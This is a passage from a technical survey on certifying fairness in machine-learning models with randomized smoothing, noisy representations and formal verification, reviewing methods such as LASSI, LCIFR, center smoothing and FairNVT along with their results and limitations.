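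A large radius shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that makes the same prediction for every input, so all of its predictions can be certified, including the wrong ones.

### From one applicant to every pair

Cohen and colleagues' radius varies from person to person. With the same noise, an applicant whose noisy copies are approved 51% of the time has a radius of only 0.0125, or $125 of income. Individual fairness requires the same rule for every pair of people, including pairs near the decision boundary.

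Yeom and Fredrikson achieved this by leaving out the majority vote. Their smoothed classifier returns the shares themselves, so its output for an applicant might be "approve with probability 0.9". They measure the distance between people with weighted metrics, in which each feature i has a weight w_i. Two of these are

L1: D(x, y) = Σ w_i · |x_i − y_i|

L2: D(x, y) = √(Σ w_i · (x_i − y_i)²)

They proved two theorems, both of which hold for every base model:

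- **Gaussian noise:** if the noise on feature i has variance 1/(2πw_i), then any two people's approval probabilities differ by at most their L2 distance. This theorem covers decisions with two possible answers.
- **Laplace noise:** if the probability density of a noise vector t is proportional to exp(−2D(0, t)), then the total variation distance between any two people's outcomes is at most D. This works for any number of answers and for a whole family of metrics that includes L1 and L2.

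The Gaussian proof is easiest to follow with a single feature:

1. As before, the model that separates two people most has a single cut-off.
2. The two people's noisy copies form identical bell curves, one shifted by the difference δ between them.
3. The difference between their approval probabilities is therefore the area under one bell curve over a strip of width δ.
4. The curve is nowhere higher than 1/(σ√(2π)), so this area is at most δ/(σ√(2π)).
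5. Setting σ² = 1/(2πw) turns this limit into √w · δ, which is the L2 distance.

With several features, the same argument applies along the line that joins the two records. The Laplace proof instead uses the fact that moving a record by a distance D multiplies the density of any noisy copy by at most e^(2D), so no answer can become more than e^(2D) times as likely. The outcomes therefore differ by at most (e^(2D) − 1)/(e^(2D) + 1), which is never more than D. When D is 0.5, the limit is 0.46.

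### What a weight does to a feature

The weights determine how much information about each feature still reaches the model. The table applies the Gaussian theorem to features scaled to a standard deviation of 1 across applicants.

| Weight | Standard deviation of the noise | Largest difference in approval probability between people 1 unit apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 (no limit) |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
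| 0.01 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 40 | 0.01 |

With a weight of 0.0001, the noise is 40 times larger than the typical difference between applicants, so almost none of the feature's information is left. A weight of zero would require infinite noise, which is equivalent to deleting the column. A regulator who wants group membership to be irrelevant can give it a weight near zero, but this does nothing about proxy features.

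Suppose the group column has a weight of 0.0001 and the postcode, coded as 0 for the south and 1 for the north, has a weight of 1. The base model approves everyone whose postcode is above 0.5. After smoothing, it approves 89% of northerners' noisy copies and 11% of southerners'. Since most Blue applicants live in the north, the average approval probability is 74% for Blue applicants and 26% for Green ones. The smoothed rule is individually fair because the metric places north and south a full unit apart. A lower weight on postcode would narrow the gap between the groups, but it would also hide legitimate information in the postcode.

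#### Impossible records

Noise creates impossible copies of a record, such as ones with negative savings or a postcode of 0.37. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) showed that discarding these copies and voting among the rest can make the certificate false. In one of its examples, with noise of 1, copies below −1 get one answer, copies above 1 get the other, and the filter discards everything in between. For a record at −0.1, 57.6% of the retained copies get the first answer, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the decision changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

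The mix of copies that pass the filter changes as the record moves, and the formula does not account for this. Khilji and colleagues correct for this by counting the discarded copies in the total. The two answers then have shares of 18.4% and 13.6%, which give the correct radius of 0.1. The usual formula remains valid if the permitted records form a convex set, meaning that any record between two permitted records is also permitted. "Savings of at least zero" meets this condition, but "postcode close to 0 or close to 1" does not. A bank can also safely round each noisy copy to the nearest possible record before running the model.

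Another option is to use different kinds of noise for numerical and categorical features. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends the certified radius to inputs that contain both kinds of feature.

### Why a yes-or-no answer breaks the guarantee

A bank has to turn an approval probability into a decision. If it approves everyone above 50%, an applicant at 51% gets a loan and one at 49% does not. Under Yeom and Fredrikson's metric, these two applicants might be only 0.02 apart, but their outcomes differ by 1.

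The majority vote does not invalidate Cohen and colleagues' guarantee, which is very weak for people near the boundary. The vote also leaves some unfair rules unchanged. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the base model has a straight boundary, the majority vote makes the same decisions as the base model. A bank that approves only applicants with incomes above $40,000 would still approve someone earning $40,001 and reject someone earning $39,999 after smoothing.

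A lottery that approves each applicant with their own probability keeps the guarantee, but two identical applicants may get different results. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, studied ways to replace such lotteries with fixed decisions. The simplest is to draw one cut-off at random and apply it to everyone. Two applicants with approval probabilities of 51% and 49% then get different decisions only if the cut-off falls between them, which has a probability of 2%.

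Wu and colleagues proved that this method preserves individual fairness as well as possible, but a single unlucky draw can greatly change the total number of loans. An earlier method kept the totals accurate but was almost as unfair to similar people as a method can be. Wu and colleagues proposed a compromise that uses hashing to assign people to buckets so that similar people usually land in the same one. It keeps both the totals and the treatment of similar people close to those of the lottery, if a suitable hashing scheme exists for the metric.

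### Results on four datasets

Yeom and Fredrikson tested smoothing on small neural networks with two hidden layers, which they had trained on noisy records.

| Dataset | Inputs | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5 numbers | whether a person earns over $50,000 |
| COMPAS | 8 features | whether a defendant reoffends within two years |
| Strategic Subject List | 8 numbers | the Chicago police's score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting |
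| Epileptic Seizure | 178 readings of brain activity from one second | whether the person is having a seizure |

With Gaussian noise, the smoothed networks roughly matched or beat the accuracy of a logistic regression while offering similar fairness guarantees. On the first three datasets, this is weak evidence of how much smoothing reduces accuracy, because the original network was within 1.5 percentage points of the logistic regression. The seizure data are more informative because the original network had an accuracy of 96.6% and the logistic regression 82.2%. There, the smoothed network stayed within 0.2 points of the original under the L1 and L2 metrics.

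This result is good, but accuracy is calculated from the model's majority answers, so it describes a version of the model without the fairness guarantee. Yeom and Fredrikson therefore also report the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The inputs are also brain signals rather than facts about a person's circumstances, so the test shows that a network can tolerate noise, but not that models for lending or sentencing could be made fair with little loss of accuracy.

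A further problem affects the L1 result but not the L2 result. To extend the Gaussian theorem to L1 metrics, Yeom and Fredrikson assume that the L2 distance is never larger than the L1 distance with the same weights. This is false for weights below 1. If two people differ by 1 on a feature with a weight of 0.25, their L2 distance is 0.5 but their L1 distance is only 0.25. To cover the L1 metric, the noise on this feature would need a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 0.8. The weights in the experiments averaged 1, so unless they were all equal, some were below 1 and the assumption failed.

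Laplace noise did worse than Gaussian noise, even under L1 metrics. Yeom and Fredrikson attribute this to the heavier tails of Laplace noise, which produce many copies that hardly resemble the original record. The effect grows with the number of features. For 178 features with a weight of 1 under the L2 metric, Laplace noise moves a record by 89 units on average, compared with about 5 for Gaussian noise.

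The experiments used 100,000 noisy copies per query. For any given pair of people, there is then at most a 0.018% chance that the difference in estimated probabilities exceeds the metric by more than 0.01. With 1,000 copies, the same confidence requires a margin of 0.1. The bound applies to each pair separately, so up to 180 in a million pairs could be expected to exceed the margin.

### Who chooses the metric

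Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, shared Zemel and colleagues' concern about finding a fair metric and doubted that individual fairness could be made practical. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) goes further, arguing that similarity between people is an essentially contested idea. People with different theories of what matters will measure it differently, and any practical metric is likely to leave out part of what it should capture.

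*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) proposes building the metric from human judgement. It assumes a fair-minded arbiter who can answer a limited number of questions, such as which of two people a third more closely resembles. The method measures everyone's distance from a few representative people and extends the results to people the arbiter has never seen.

Yeom and Fredrikson start from the model instead. They argue that it may be easier to judge whether a given metric is reasonable than to construct one, so they look for the smallest metric under which an existing model is individually fair. For a linear model, this is the L1 metric whose weights are the sizes of the model's coefficients. Suppose a bank's score is

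0.30 × income + 0.05 × savings + 0.20 × postcode

A regulator can see at once that living in the north counts the same as two-thirds of a unit of income, and can ask the bank to justify this.

Such a metric describes how a model behaves but doesn't show that the model is fair. Yeom and Fredrikson prove that every model is individually fair if the distance between two people is defined as the difference between the model's outputs for them. Even a model that explicitly penalizes one race is individually fair under a metric that counts race as a difference between people, so a person still has to examine the metric and reject it.

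Their experiments show how easily this step can be left out. They could not calculate the smallest metric for a neural network, so they set the metric's weights in proportion to those of a logistic regression trained on the same data. A feature that predicts the recorded labels well therefore gets a large weight and little noise, even if it is a proxy and the labels reflect past discrimination.

#### Is similar treatment enough?

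In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) accepts individual fairness as one useful tool but argues that it cannot define fairness. He gives four reasons.

The first objection is that a system can treat similar people similarly and still treat them badly. A university that rejects every applicant satisfies individual fairness under any similarity metric. Fleisher's other example is a system that scores people's risk of reoffending and satisfies individual fairness. If its creators raise everyone's score by the same unjustified amount, the system still satisfies individual fairness because the differences between scores do not change. Smoothing can itself produce a blanket rejection, since enough noise makes any model's output constant. Fleisher argues that universal rejection is unfair, and not just wrong for some other reason, because a capable applicant who called it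 unfair would be using the word correctly. The objection also applies to demographic parity and equalized odds, since rejecting everyone satisfies both.

His second reason is that human arbiters may share a bias. Averaging their judgements removes random errors but not this bias, so a metric learned from their answers may encode prejudice. He suggests checking such metrics against group measures, which can reveal a bias that appears only in the aggregate.

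The third reason is the most serious for smoothing. Fleisher compares two universities that both use race to predict which applicants will succeed. One prefers white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to do well. The other raises Black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each is individually fair under some metric. Anyone who condemns the first and accepts the second must already have decided which uses of race are fair. Choosing how much noise to add to each feature therefore requires a moral judgement that the theorem cannot supply.

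Finally, some values may have no common scale. An admissions officer might be unable to rank a gifted musician against a devoted carer, even if one of them had a slightly better exam result. If so, no single number can express how similar the two applicants are.

*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) shows that someone who controls the features and the metric can also exploit this freedom, because some choices make the requirement very weak. Individual fairness still has a practical advantage for people who want to complain. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any violation of an individual notion of fairness should leave finite evidence. Under Dwork and colleagues' condition, a rejected applicant needs to find only one person close to them under the metric who had much better chances.

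### Randomizing only the sensitive attribute

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, avoid the choice of a metric by using a narrower definition. A model is individually fair in their sense if changing a person's sensitive attribute, and nothing else, never changes the decision. Their method adds randomness during training only:

1. Start with a neural network that a verification program has proved fair for every possible input. This is feasible because an untrained network can give nearly the same output for everyone.
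2. At each training step, replace each person's sensitive value with a random other value with some probability. This is randomized response, a technique that survey researchers use to protect people who answer embarrassing questions.
3. Choose that probability so that, on average, the step does not make the network depend on the sensitive value.

The finished network needs only one run per applicant. Zhang and Sun tested it on six datasets by changing the sensitive attribute of each person in the test data. The table gives four of their results, including one for predicting which law students pass the bar exam.

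| Dataset and attribute | Decisions unchanged, ordinary training | Decisions unchanged, randomized training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 96.4% | 100% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| COMPAS, race | 90.1% | 100% | 72.5% | 67.8% |
| Heritage Health, gender | 64.1% | 100% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Law school, gender | 25.6% | 100% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

Changing law students' recorded gender changed the ordinary network's prediction for three-quarters of them, although a network could predict just as well without using gender. Accuracy fell substantially only on COMPAS.

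The guarantee is weaker than the title suggests. The central theorem concerns the expected result of a training step and assumes the step is very small, whereas real steps have a finite size and use a limited sample of random replacements. Zhang and Sun bound the probability of a large deviation in a single step, but they do not add up the deviations over a training run. The perfect test scores are encouraging, but they cover only the people in the test data.

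A bank could also meet this definition with certainty by deleting the sensitive column. Zhang and Sun do not include this option among the four methods they compare with theirs. The definition is in effect fairness through unawareness. The postcode rule from the lending example satisfies it, since changing an applicant from Blue to Green while keeping the postcode does not affect the loan. Smoothing with a suitable metric is more demanding because it also limits how differently a model can treat people whose incomes or postcodes differ slightly.

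On the Adult dataset, randomized training took 122 seconds, only 2% longer than ordinary training. Verifying the starting network took another 38 minutes, but a bank would need to do this only once, whereas smoothing requires extra computation for every applicant.

### The cost of noise and sampling

Noise blurs useful differences between inputs along with irrelevant ones. Cohen and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. In the table, an answer counts as certified if it is correct and its radius is at least the one given.

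| Noise (σ) | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 |
| 1 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

These figures do not carry over directly to loan applications. A photograph has many neighbouring pixels that show the same thing, so a network can average out some of the noise, but a loan record may list a person's income only once. On the other hand, a yes-or-no decision is easier than choosing among 1,000 categories. Average figures can also hide unequal losses among classes or groups.

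The theorems apply to any model, but a model trained without noise usually performs poorly on noisy inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy falls sharply when the base model was trained only on clean data. A bank that buys a finished model and smooths it may therefore get poor decisions. Training with noise avoids this problem but requires extra computation and reduces accuracy somewhat on clean records.

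Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics processor, so certifying 50,000 would take about 1,500 hours. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the procedure then abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. Models for tabular data are usually far smaller, and Cullen and colleagues point out that the runs are independent, so a bank can spread them over many processors.

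Researchers are also trying to use samples more efficiently. *RRISE* (2026) describes methods that use fewer samples on easy inputs and more on ambiguous ones. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitute certificates that require less computation and have marginal guarantees, which usually means the guarantees hold on average over inputs. An average guarantee would not suit individual fairness, which is meant to hold for each person.

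#### Tighter radii

Certified radii are often smaller than the distance at which anyone can find a changed answer. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon et al., 2025) addresses two causes, one of which is statistical. With 1,000 categories, a standard method divides the permitted risk of error among 1,000 confidence intervals, which makes each of them wide. The paper's method groups the unlikely categories together and typically needs only three to five intervals. This tightens the certificate without extra computation, but it does not help with a loan decision, which has only two answers.

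The other cause of the gap is that Cohen and colleagues' proof allows for a base model with an abrupt boundary, while real networks trained on noise change more gradually. Taking this smoothness into account gives larger radii, especially when the model is unsure, but it is difficult to prove how smooth a network is. For one image network trained without noise, Delattre and colleagues estimated that the output changes at a rate of at most 235 near typical inputs, but the limit they could prove was about 23 billion. The larger radii use the estimate, so they help explain the gap but are not valid certificates.

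*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adapts the noise to the input. One smoothed model chooses the noise level, and a second uses it to classify. The prediction is guaranteed to stay the same only while both models are stable, so the certified radius is the smaller of their two radii. For example, if the choice of noise is stable within 0.4 and the classification within 0.6, the certified radius is 0.4. This method can improve the balance between accuracy and robustness for individual inputs. However, Yeom and Fredrikson's theorems assume the same noise for every input, so extending their guarantee for all pairs to this method would need a new proof.

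## Smoothing learned representations

Adding noise to a record makes sense only if nearby records belong to similar people. That assumption is reasonable for income and savings but not for photographs, because a slightly paler version of the same face differs in almost every pixel. Researchers have therefore combined smoothing with learned representations. For individual fairness, they train an encoder to place similar people close together, then use smoothing to prove that a classifier gives them the same output. For group fairness, they add noise to the representation so that whoever produces it can estimate how much the representation reveals about group membership.

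### Placing similar people close together

Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, introduced a method called LCIFR for tables of personal data. It uses no smoothing, but later work follows its plan. The regulator states similarity as a yes-or-no rule instead of a distance. For example, two people might count as similar if they match on every categorical feature except race and differ only slightly on the numerical ones. The rest of the work goes as follows:

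1. The producer trains the encoder. For each person in the data, a search looks for a similar person, real or imaginary, whose representation is too far away. The fairness loss penalizes the excess distance, and a task loss keeps the representation useful.
2. For each new applicant, the producer calculates ε, the most that any number in the representation can change across all similar people.
3. The consumer receives the representation and ε, and checks whether its classifier gives the same answer everywhere within ε.

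Suppose a bank's classifier adds twice the first number to the second and approves applicants whose total is above 0. If ε is 0.3, the total can change by at most 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. An applicant with a total of 1.2 therefore gets a certificate, while one with a total of 0.5 does not. The bank can do this check without the similarity rule or the original record.

The certificate covers one person at a time and, unlike smoothing certificates, has no probability of error. People without a certificate may still receive equal treatment, because the region within ε also contains representations that no similar person has. The table gives results for a rule that allows both categorical differences and small numerical ones.

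| Dataset | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, LCIFR | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, LCIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47.5% | 97.6% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| COMPAS | 30.9% | 75.6% | 65.6% | 63.7% |
| German credit | 68.0% | 95.5% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Heritage Health | 24.7% | 97.3% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Law school | 11.6% | 28.9% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

The law school figure is low partly because Ruoss and colleagues gave the fairness loss little weight there.

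To find ε, the producer uses a mixed-integer solver, a program that finds exact maxima when some unknowns are yes-or-no choices. Each neuron in these encoders outputs zero for a negative input and passes on a positive one, so the solver has to consider both cases if the neuron's input can be negative for one person and positive for a similar one. The encoders had at most 20 hidden neurons, which gives about a million combinations at worst, and certification took 1.23 seconds or less per person on average. Each further neuron can double the number of combinations. Good solvers skip most of them, and Ruoss and colleagues also tried larger encoders, but networks for photographs have thousands of neurons.

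### LASSI

Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, extended the plan to photographs with a method called LASSI. A generative model takes the place of the similarity rule, and smoothing takes the place of the solver:

1. A normalizing flow called Glow turns each photograph into a code, a list of numbers from which it can rebuild the photograph exactly.
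2. The average code of photographs labelled "pale skin", minus the average code of the others, gives a direction. Moving a code in this direction and rebuilding the photograph makes the skin paler, and moving it the other way makes the skin darker. All faces on a line through the original, up to one such difference either way, count as similar.
3. The producer trains an encoder that turns codes into representations of 512 numbers. For each photograph, training draws ten random points on the line and penalizes the largest distance between their representations and the original's. A task loss keeps the representation useful.
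4. A procedure called center smoothing makes the encoder's output more stable and calculates a limit on how far it can move for any face on the line.
5. The consumer trains a classifier on the representations and smooths it with Cohen and colleagues' method, which gives a certified radius.
6. If the certified radius is larger than the limit from step 4, every face on the line gets the same answer.

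For example, if the representation can move by at most 3, the photograph gets a certificate when the certified radius is 4 but not when it is 2.

The noise in step 4 is a random shift along the line, so it changes only what varies along the line. The noise in step 5 affects all 512 numbers. The two steps have failure probabilities of 1% and 0.1%, so a certificate is correct with a probability of at least 98.9%.

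#### Center smoothing

A majority vote doesn't work for representations, because two noisy copies of an input almost never produce the same one. Averaging the outputs would work, but a single extreme output can move the average a long way. If 99 noisy copies give a value near 0 and one gives 1,000, the average is about 10. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) instead uses the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs, which stays near 0 in this example.

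They prove that this center cannot move far:

1. Choose a radius R large enough that a ball around the original's center contains more than half of the noisy outputs of every similar input.
2. For any similar input, a ball of radius R then contains more than half of its outputs, so its own smallest ball has a radius of at most R.
3. The two balls together contain more than 100% of that input's outputs, so they must overlap.
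4. Both centers are within R of any point in the overlap, so they are at most 2R apart.

The procedure finds R with the same bell-curve argument as the certified radius. In LASSI's main experiments, similar faces lie up to 1 unit from the original along the line, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.65. A ball that contains 94% of the original's noisy outputs must then contain at least half of the noisy outputs of every similar face. Allowing for sampling error raises the 94% to about 96%.

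Finding the exact smallest ball can take too long, so Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This weakens the limit from 2R to 3R. If 96% of the outputs are within 0.5 of that point, the representation can move by at most 1.5. The procedure gives no answer if a second sample doesn't confirm that the ball contains enough of the outputs.

#### Results on faces

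Peychev and colleagues tested LASSI on two CelebA tasks, predicting smiling and predicting earrings. They compared it with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds random faces from each photograph's line to the training data. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the share of photographs with a certificate.

| Task and sensitive attribute | Ordinary training | Augmentation | LASSI |
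|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, pale skin | 86.3% / 0.6% | 85.7% / 12.2% | 85.9% / 98.0% |
| Smiling, youth | 86.3% / 38.2% | 85.9% / 43.0% | 86.3% / 98.8% |
| Smiling, heavy make-up | 86.3% / 0.4% | 85.3% / 13.7% | 85.6% / 91.3% |
| Smiling, pale skin, youth and blond hair | 86.2% / 0.0% | 86.4% / 3.6% | 85.5% / 86.5% |
| Earrings, pale skin | 81.3% / 24.3% | 81.0% / 40.4% | 85.0% / 98.5% |

The rise from 0.6% to 98.0% overstates the change in how the models treat people. Peychev and colleagues also compared the answer for each photograph with the answers at the two ends of its line. With pale skin as the attribute, the ordinary model gave the same answer all three times for 78.4% of photographs, and LASSI did so for 99.6%. These figures are upper limits, because the answer could still change elsewhere on the line. The ordinary model still probably treated many more than 0.6% of people consistently,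 and LASSI made that consistency both more common and provable.

LASSI's loss of accuracy looks small partly because the baseline was already weak. The baseline, which works from Glow's codes and uses the same smoothing, recognized smiles with 86.3% accuracy. An ordinary image network trained directly on the photographs reached 90.9% on the same test images, 5 points above LASSI.

Peychev and colleagues obtained these results on 312 images, every 64th in the test set, because the sampling takes up to 6 seconds per image. Testing the full set could take about 33 hours for each model. LASSI was also less reliable on larger images. When the researchers doubled the height and width without changing the settings, the certified share for smiling and pale skin fell to 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points over five runs.

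Predicting age was harder. The FairFace dataset has 97,698 photographs, balanced across seven racial groups, and the sensitive attribute was whether a face was labeled "Black". The faces counted as similar spanned half the usual distance along the line.

| Age task | Accuracy, ordinary training | Certified, ordinary training | Accuracy, LASSI | Certified, LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under or over 30 | 69.0% | 5.7% | 72.0% | 95.0% |
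| Three age groups | 67.0% | 0.0% | 65.1% | 90.8% |
| Nine age groups | 42.2% | 0.0% | 41.5% | 65.9% |

The best models at the time were about 60% accurate on the nine age groups. LASSI's certified share on this task is much higher than its accuracy, so many of its certificates must cover wrong predictions.

#### Tasks the producer did not foresee

For unknown tasks, Peychev and colleagues trained the CelebA encoder with a reconstruction loss and no labels, then trained classifiers for seven tasks. With pale skin as the sensitive attribute, between 91.2% and 94.0% of test images received certificates. With pale skin, youth and blond hair together, the range was 80.4% to 87.0%.

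The effect on accuracy varied by task. The classifier for wavy hair was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 76.3% for an ordinary image network. The classifier for an open mouth was right 81.5% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. An encoder trained this way can thus meet the fairness test on a new task while losing much of the information the task needs.

Each consumer also has to smooth its own classifier and calculate a certified radius for every person, and a consumer that wants to discriminate can skip these steps. LASSI therefore helps consumers that want to prove they are fair, whereas a FARE certificate also limits those that don't.

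### How the guarantee depends on the generative model

A LASSI certificate covers exactly the faces on Glow's line. Peychev and colleagues warn that a person might consider other faces equally similar, and that Glow may be unable to produce some combinations of features. Moving along the line can also change features other than skin tone. If pale skin tends to occur with certain hairstyles or lighting in CelebA, the difference between the average codes includes those features too.

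The direction of the line has a large effect on the results. Peychev and colleagues tested three ways of choosing it, with smiling as the task and pale skin as the attribute. The ordinary model's certified share was 0.6% when they used the difference between averages, 34.0% when they took the direction from a linear classifier that predicts pale skin, and 89.0% when they used a method designed to reduce correlations with the task. The model's training was the same each time, though part of the variation may come from the length of the line. LASSI had the highest certified share in all three cases, but its advantage over ordinary training fell from 97 percentage points with the first method to about 10 with the third.

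CelebA cannot be used to check which line is right, because it has no photographs of the same person with different skin tones. So Peychev and colleagues ran a test on computer-generated pictures of simple objects, where they had pictures of the same object from 15 angles. The sensitive attribute was the angle, and the task was to name the object's hue. They made hue depend on angle in the training data.

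| Measure on 300 test pictures | Ordinary training | LASSI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 32.0% | 100% |
| Certified | 0% | 81.3% |
| Different answers for the same object at different true angles | 69.3% | 0.3% |

LASSI gave consistent answers at the true angles for every certified picture, which supports the method. However, it was inconsistent on only 0.3% of pictures, so a false certificate had hardly any chance to appear. The researchers also calculated the directions from images with known angles, whereas face datasets usually have only rough labels such as "pale".

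### Formal certificates for gendered wording

Text has a similar problem because changing "he" to "she" alters the meaning only slightly but replaces one word with another. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) apply LCIFR's idea to small language models and check the result by formal verification instead of smoothing.

One method first trains the embedding layer, which turns each word into a list of numbers, to give words such as "man" and "woman" nearly identical numbers while keeping unrelated words apart. It then freezes this layer and trains the rest of the model. To check a sentence, a program encloses every small change to its embeddings in a zonotope, a symmetrical shape with flat sides, and calculates a second shape that contains every output the model could give for those changes. The program looks for the largest change that provably leaves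 the prediction the same. If that change is larger than the greatest distance between gendered words, the program certifies the prediction for all combinations of those words at once.

Chen and colleagues turned records from the Adult dataset into sentences and trained models to predict income. A model with 8 transformer blocks, the repeated units of a language model, was 88% accurate, and 90% of the 50 test sentences received certificates. A model with 10 blocks was equally accurate, but only 12% of the sentences received certificates. The larger model may be less fair, or it may be harder to verify because the enclosing shape can grow too large as it passes through more blocks. Chen and colleagues left out pretrained models such as BERT because verifying them would take too much computation.

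Even the 90% figure is uncertain, because the paper describes the 50 sentences both as held out from training and as drawn from the training set, and the sample is small either way. Chen and colleagues argue that gender has a legitimate role in prediction because accuracy was only 82% to 83% when they removed gendered terms. But the 8-block model's predictions provably ignored gendered wording in 90% of the sentences, so the extra accuracy probably came from something else. As with Zhang and Sun's method, the certificate does not cover proxies, such as occupation.

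LASSI's sampling works with a network of any size, but its certificates have a small probability of error. The certificates from Chen and colleagues' method have no such probability of error if the program works correctly.

### Noise that makes group fairness measurable

To ensure equality between groups, the producer of the representations needs to know the total variation distance between the groups' representations, which is an upper bound on the demographic parity gap of any classifier that uses them. In *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) proved that no method can estimate this distance reliably for every population if the encoder keeps too much detail.

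Suppose an encoder uses 10,000 equally common codes, and everyone who shares a code belongs to the same group. Someone who knew which codes belonged to the Blue group could cause a gap of 1. But if the producer has a sample of only 1,000 people, the probability that a new applicant's code doesn't appear in the sample is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%. The producer can only guess the group of those applicants, so the best adversary it can build from the sample produces a gap of about 0.1.

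FARE solves this problem by limiting the number of codes. Gitiaux and Rangwala instead add Gaussian noise to the representation before releasing it. Each person in the sample then stands for a bell curve of possible representations and gives information about everyone nearby. The producer adds up the bell curves for each group and compares the two totals. The average error of this estimate is at most

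2 · exp(r² / 2σ²) · (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people sampled from the two groups, and r is the greatest distance from zero of any representation before noise is added. With r = 1 and 10,000 people per group, the limit is 0.07 for σ = 1 and 0.30 for σ = 0.5. For σ = 0.25 it is 119, which is useless because a gap cannot exceed 1.

#### What the noise hides

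Noise also hides some group information directly. Suppose one number in the representation is 0 for every Blue applicant and 1 for every Green applicant. Another is 0 for the half of applicants who default and 1 for the half who repay. The producer adds the same noise to both numbers.

| Noise (σ) | Total variation distance between groups | Best accuracy in predicting repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
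| 0.25 | 0.95 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 55% |

Noise of 4 leaves little information about the group, but predictions of repayment are then only slightly better than chance. The encoder therefore has to remove most of the group information itself. If training brings the group averages to within 0.1 of each other and leaves repayers and defaulters one unit apart, noise of 0.25 reduces the distance between the groups to 0.16 and still allows 98% accuracy. In Gitiaux and Rangwala's method, the fairness loss is the estimated distance itself, so training needs no adversary.

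They compared the method with two kinds of adversarial training on two artificial datasets, one of points on two rolled-up sheets and the other of pictures of simple shapes. After training, they froze each encoder and trained a new network to predict the sensitive attribute. The table gives the median gaps over 100 runs.

| Dataset and method | Gap estimated by the producer | Gap found by the new network |
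|---|---|---|
| Sheets, ordinary adversary | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Sheets, adversary with group-averaged loss | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Sheets, noise | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Shapes, ordinary adversary | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Shapes, adversary with group-averaged loss | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Shapes, noise | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The estimates with noise were far better but still too low on both datasets, so a producer could not have used them as upper limits. On the sheets, noise also raised the reconstruction error to 1.19, compared with 0.09 or less for the adversaries. On the Adult dataset, Gitiaux and Rangwala found that noise did not clearly worsen the overall balance between accuracy and parity.

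#### Is an average guarantee enough?

The theorem limits the error only on average over possible samples, so Jovanović and colleagues do not count it as a practical certificate. A standard tool, McDiarmid's inequality, can largely meet this objection. It applies to quantities that depend only slightly on any one observation. With 10,000 people in each group, replacing one of them changes the estimated distance by at most 1/10,000, and the inequality adds a margin of about 0.02 for 95% confidence. The producer would have to calculate the estimate on people whose data was not used to train the encoder.

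The size of the bound is a more serious problem. Gitiaux and Rangwala report noise of only 0.015 in their accuracy test on Adult. With about 34,000 people in the training data, the bound would be below 1 only if every representation were within about 0.04 of zero. The theorem gives a reason why noise helps, but it isn't a useful certificate at a noise level like this unless the representations are extremely compact.

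### Adding noise to only part of a representation

Noise also blurs useful information, so a producer might prefer to add it only to the part of the representation that encodes the sensitive attribute. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) does this with a pretrained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The method leaves the transformer unchanged and attaches two small sets of trainable layers. One produces a part of the representation for the task, and the other produces a sensitive part, which is trained to predict an attribute such as gender.

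Further losses push the two parts to contain different information. The method then limits the length of the sensitive part, adds Gaussian noise to it and joins it to the task part. A classifier predicts from the result, while a penalty on the demographic parity gap discourages it from using any remaining group information.

Tang and colleagues added these components one at a time. The table shows results for two CelebA tasks, predicting smiling with gender as the sensitive attribute and predicting big noses with age. Gaps are in percentage points.

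| Version | Smiling: accuracy | Parity gap | Big nose: accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task part only | 89.6% | 16.4 | 81.2% | 30.8 |
| With parity penalty | 91.4% | 11.1 | 80.7% | 22.2 |
| With sensitive part and separation losses | 92.5% | 12.3 | 83.2% | 27.2 |
| With noise (full method) | 93.1% | 9.1 | 83.4% | 22.9 |

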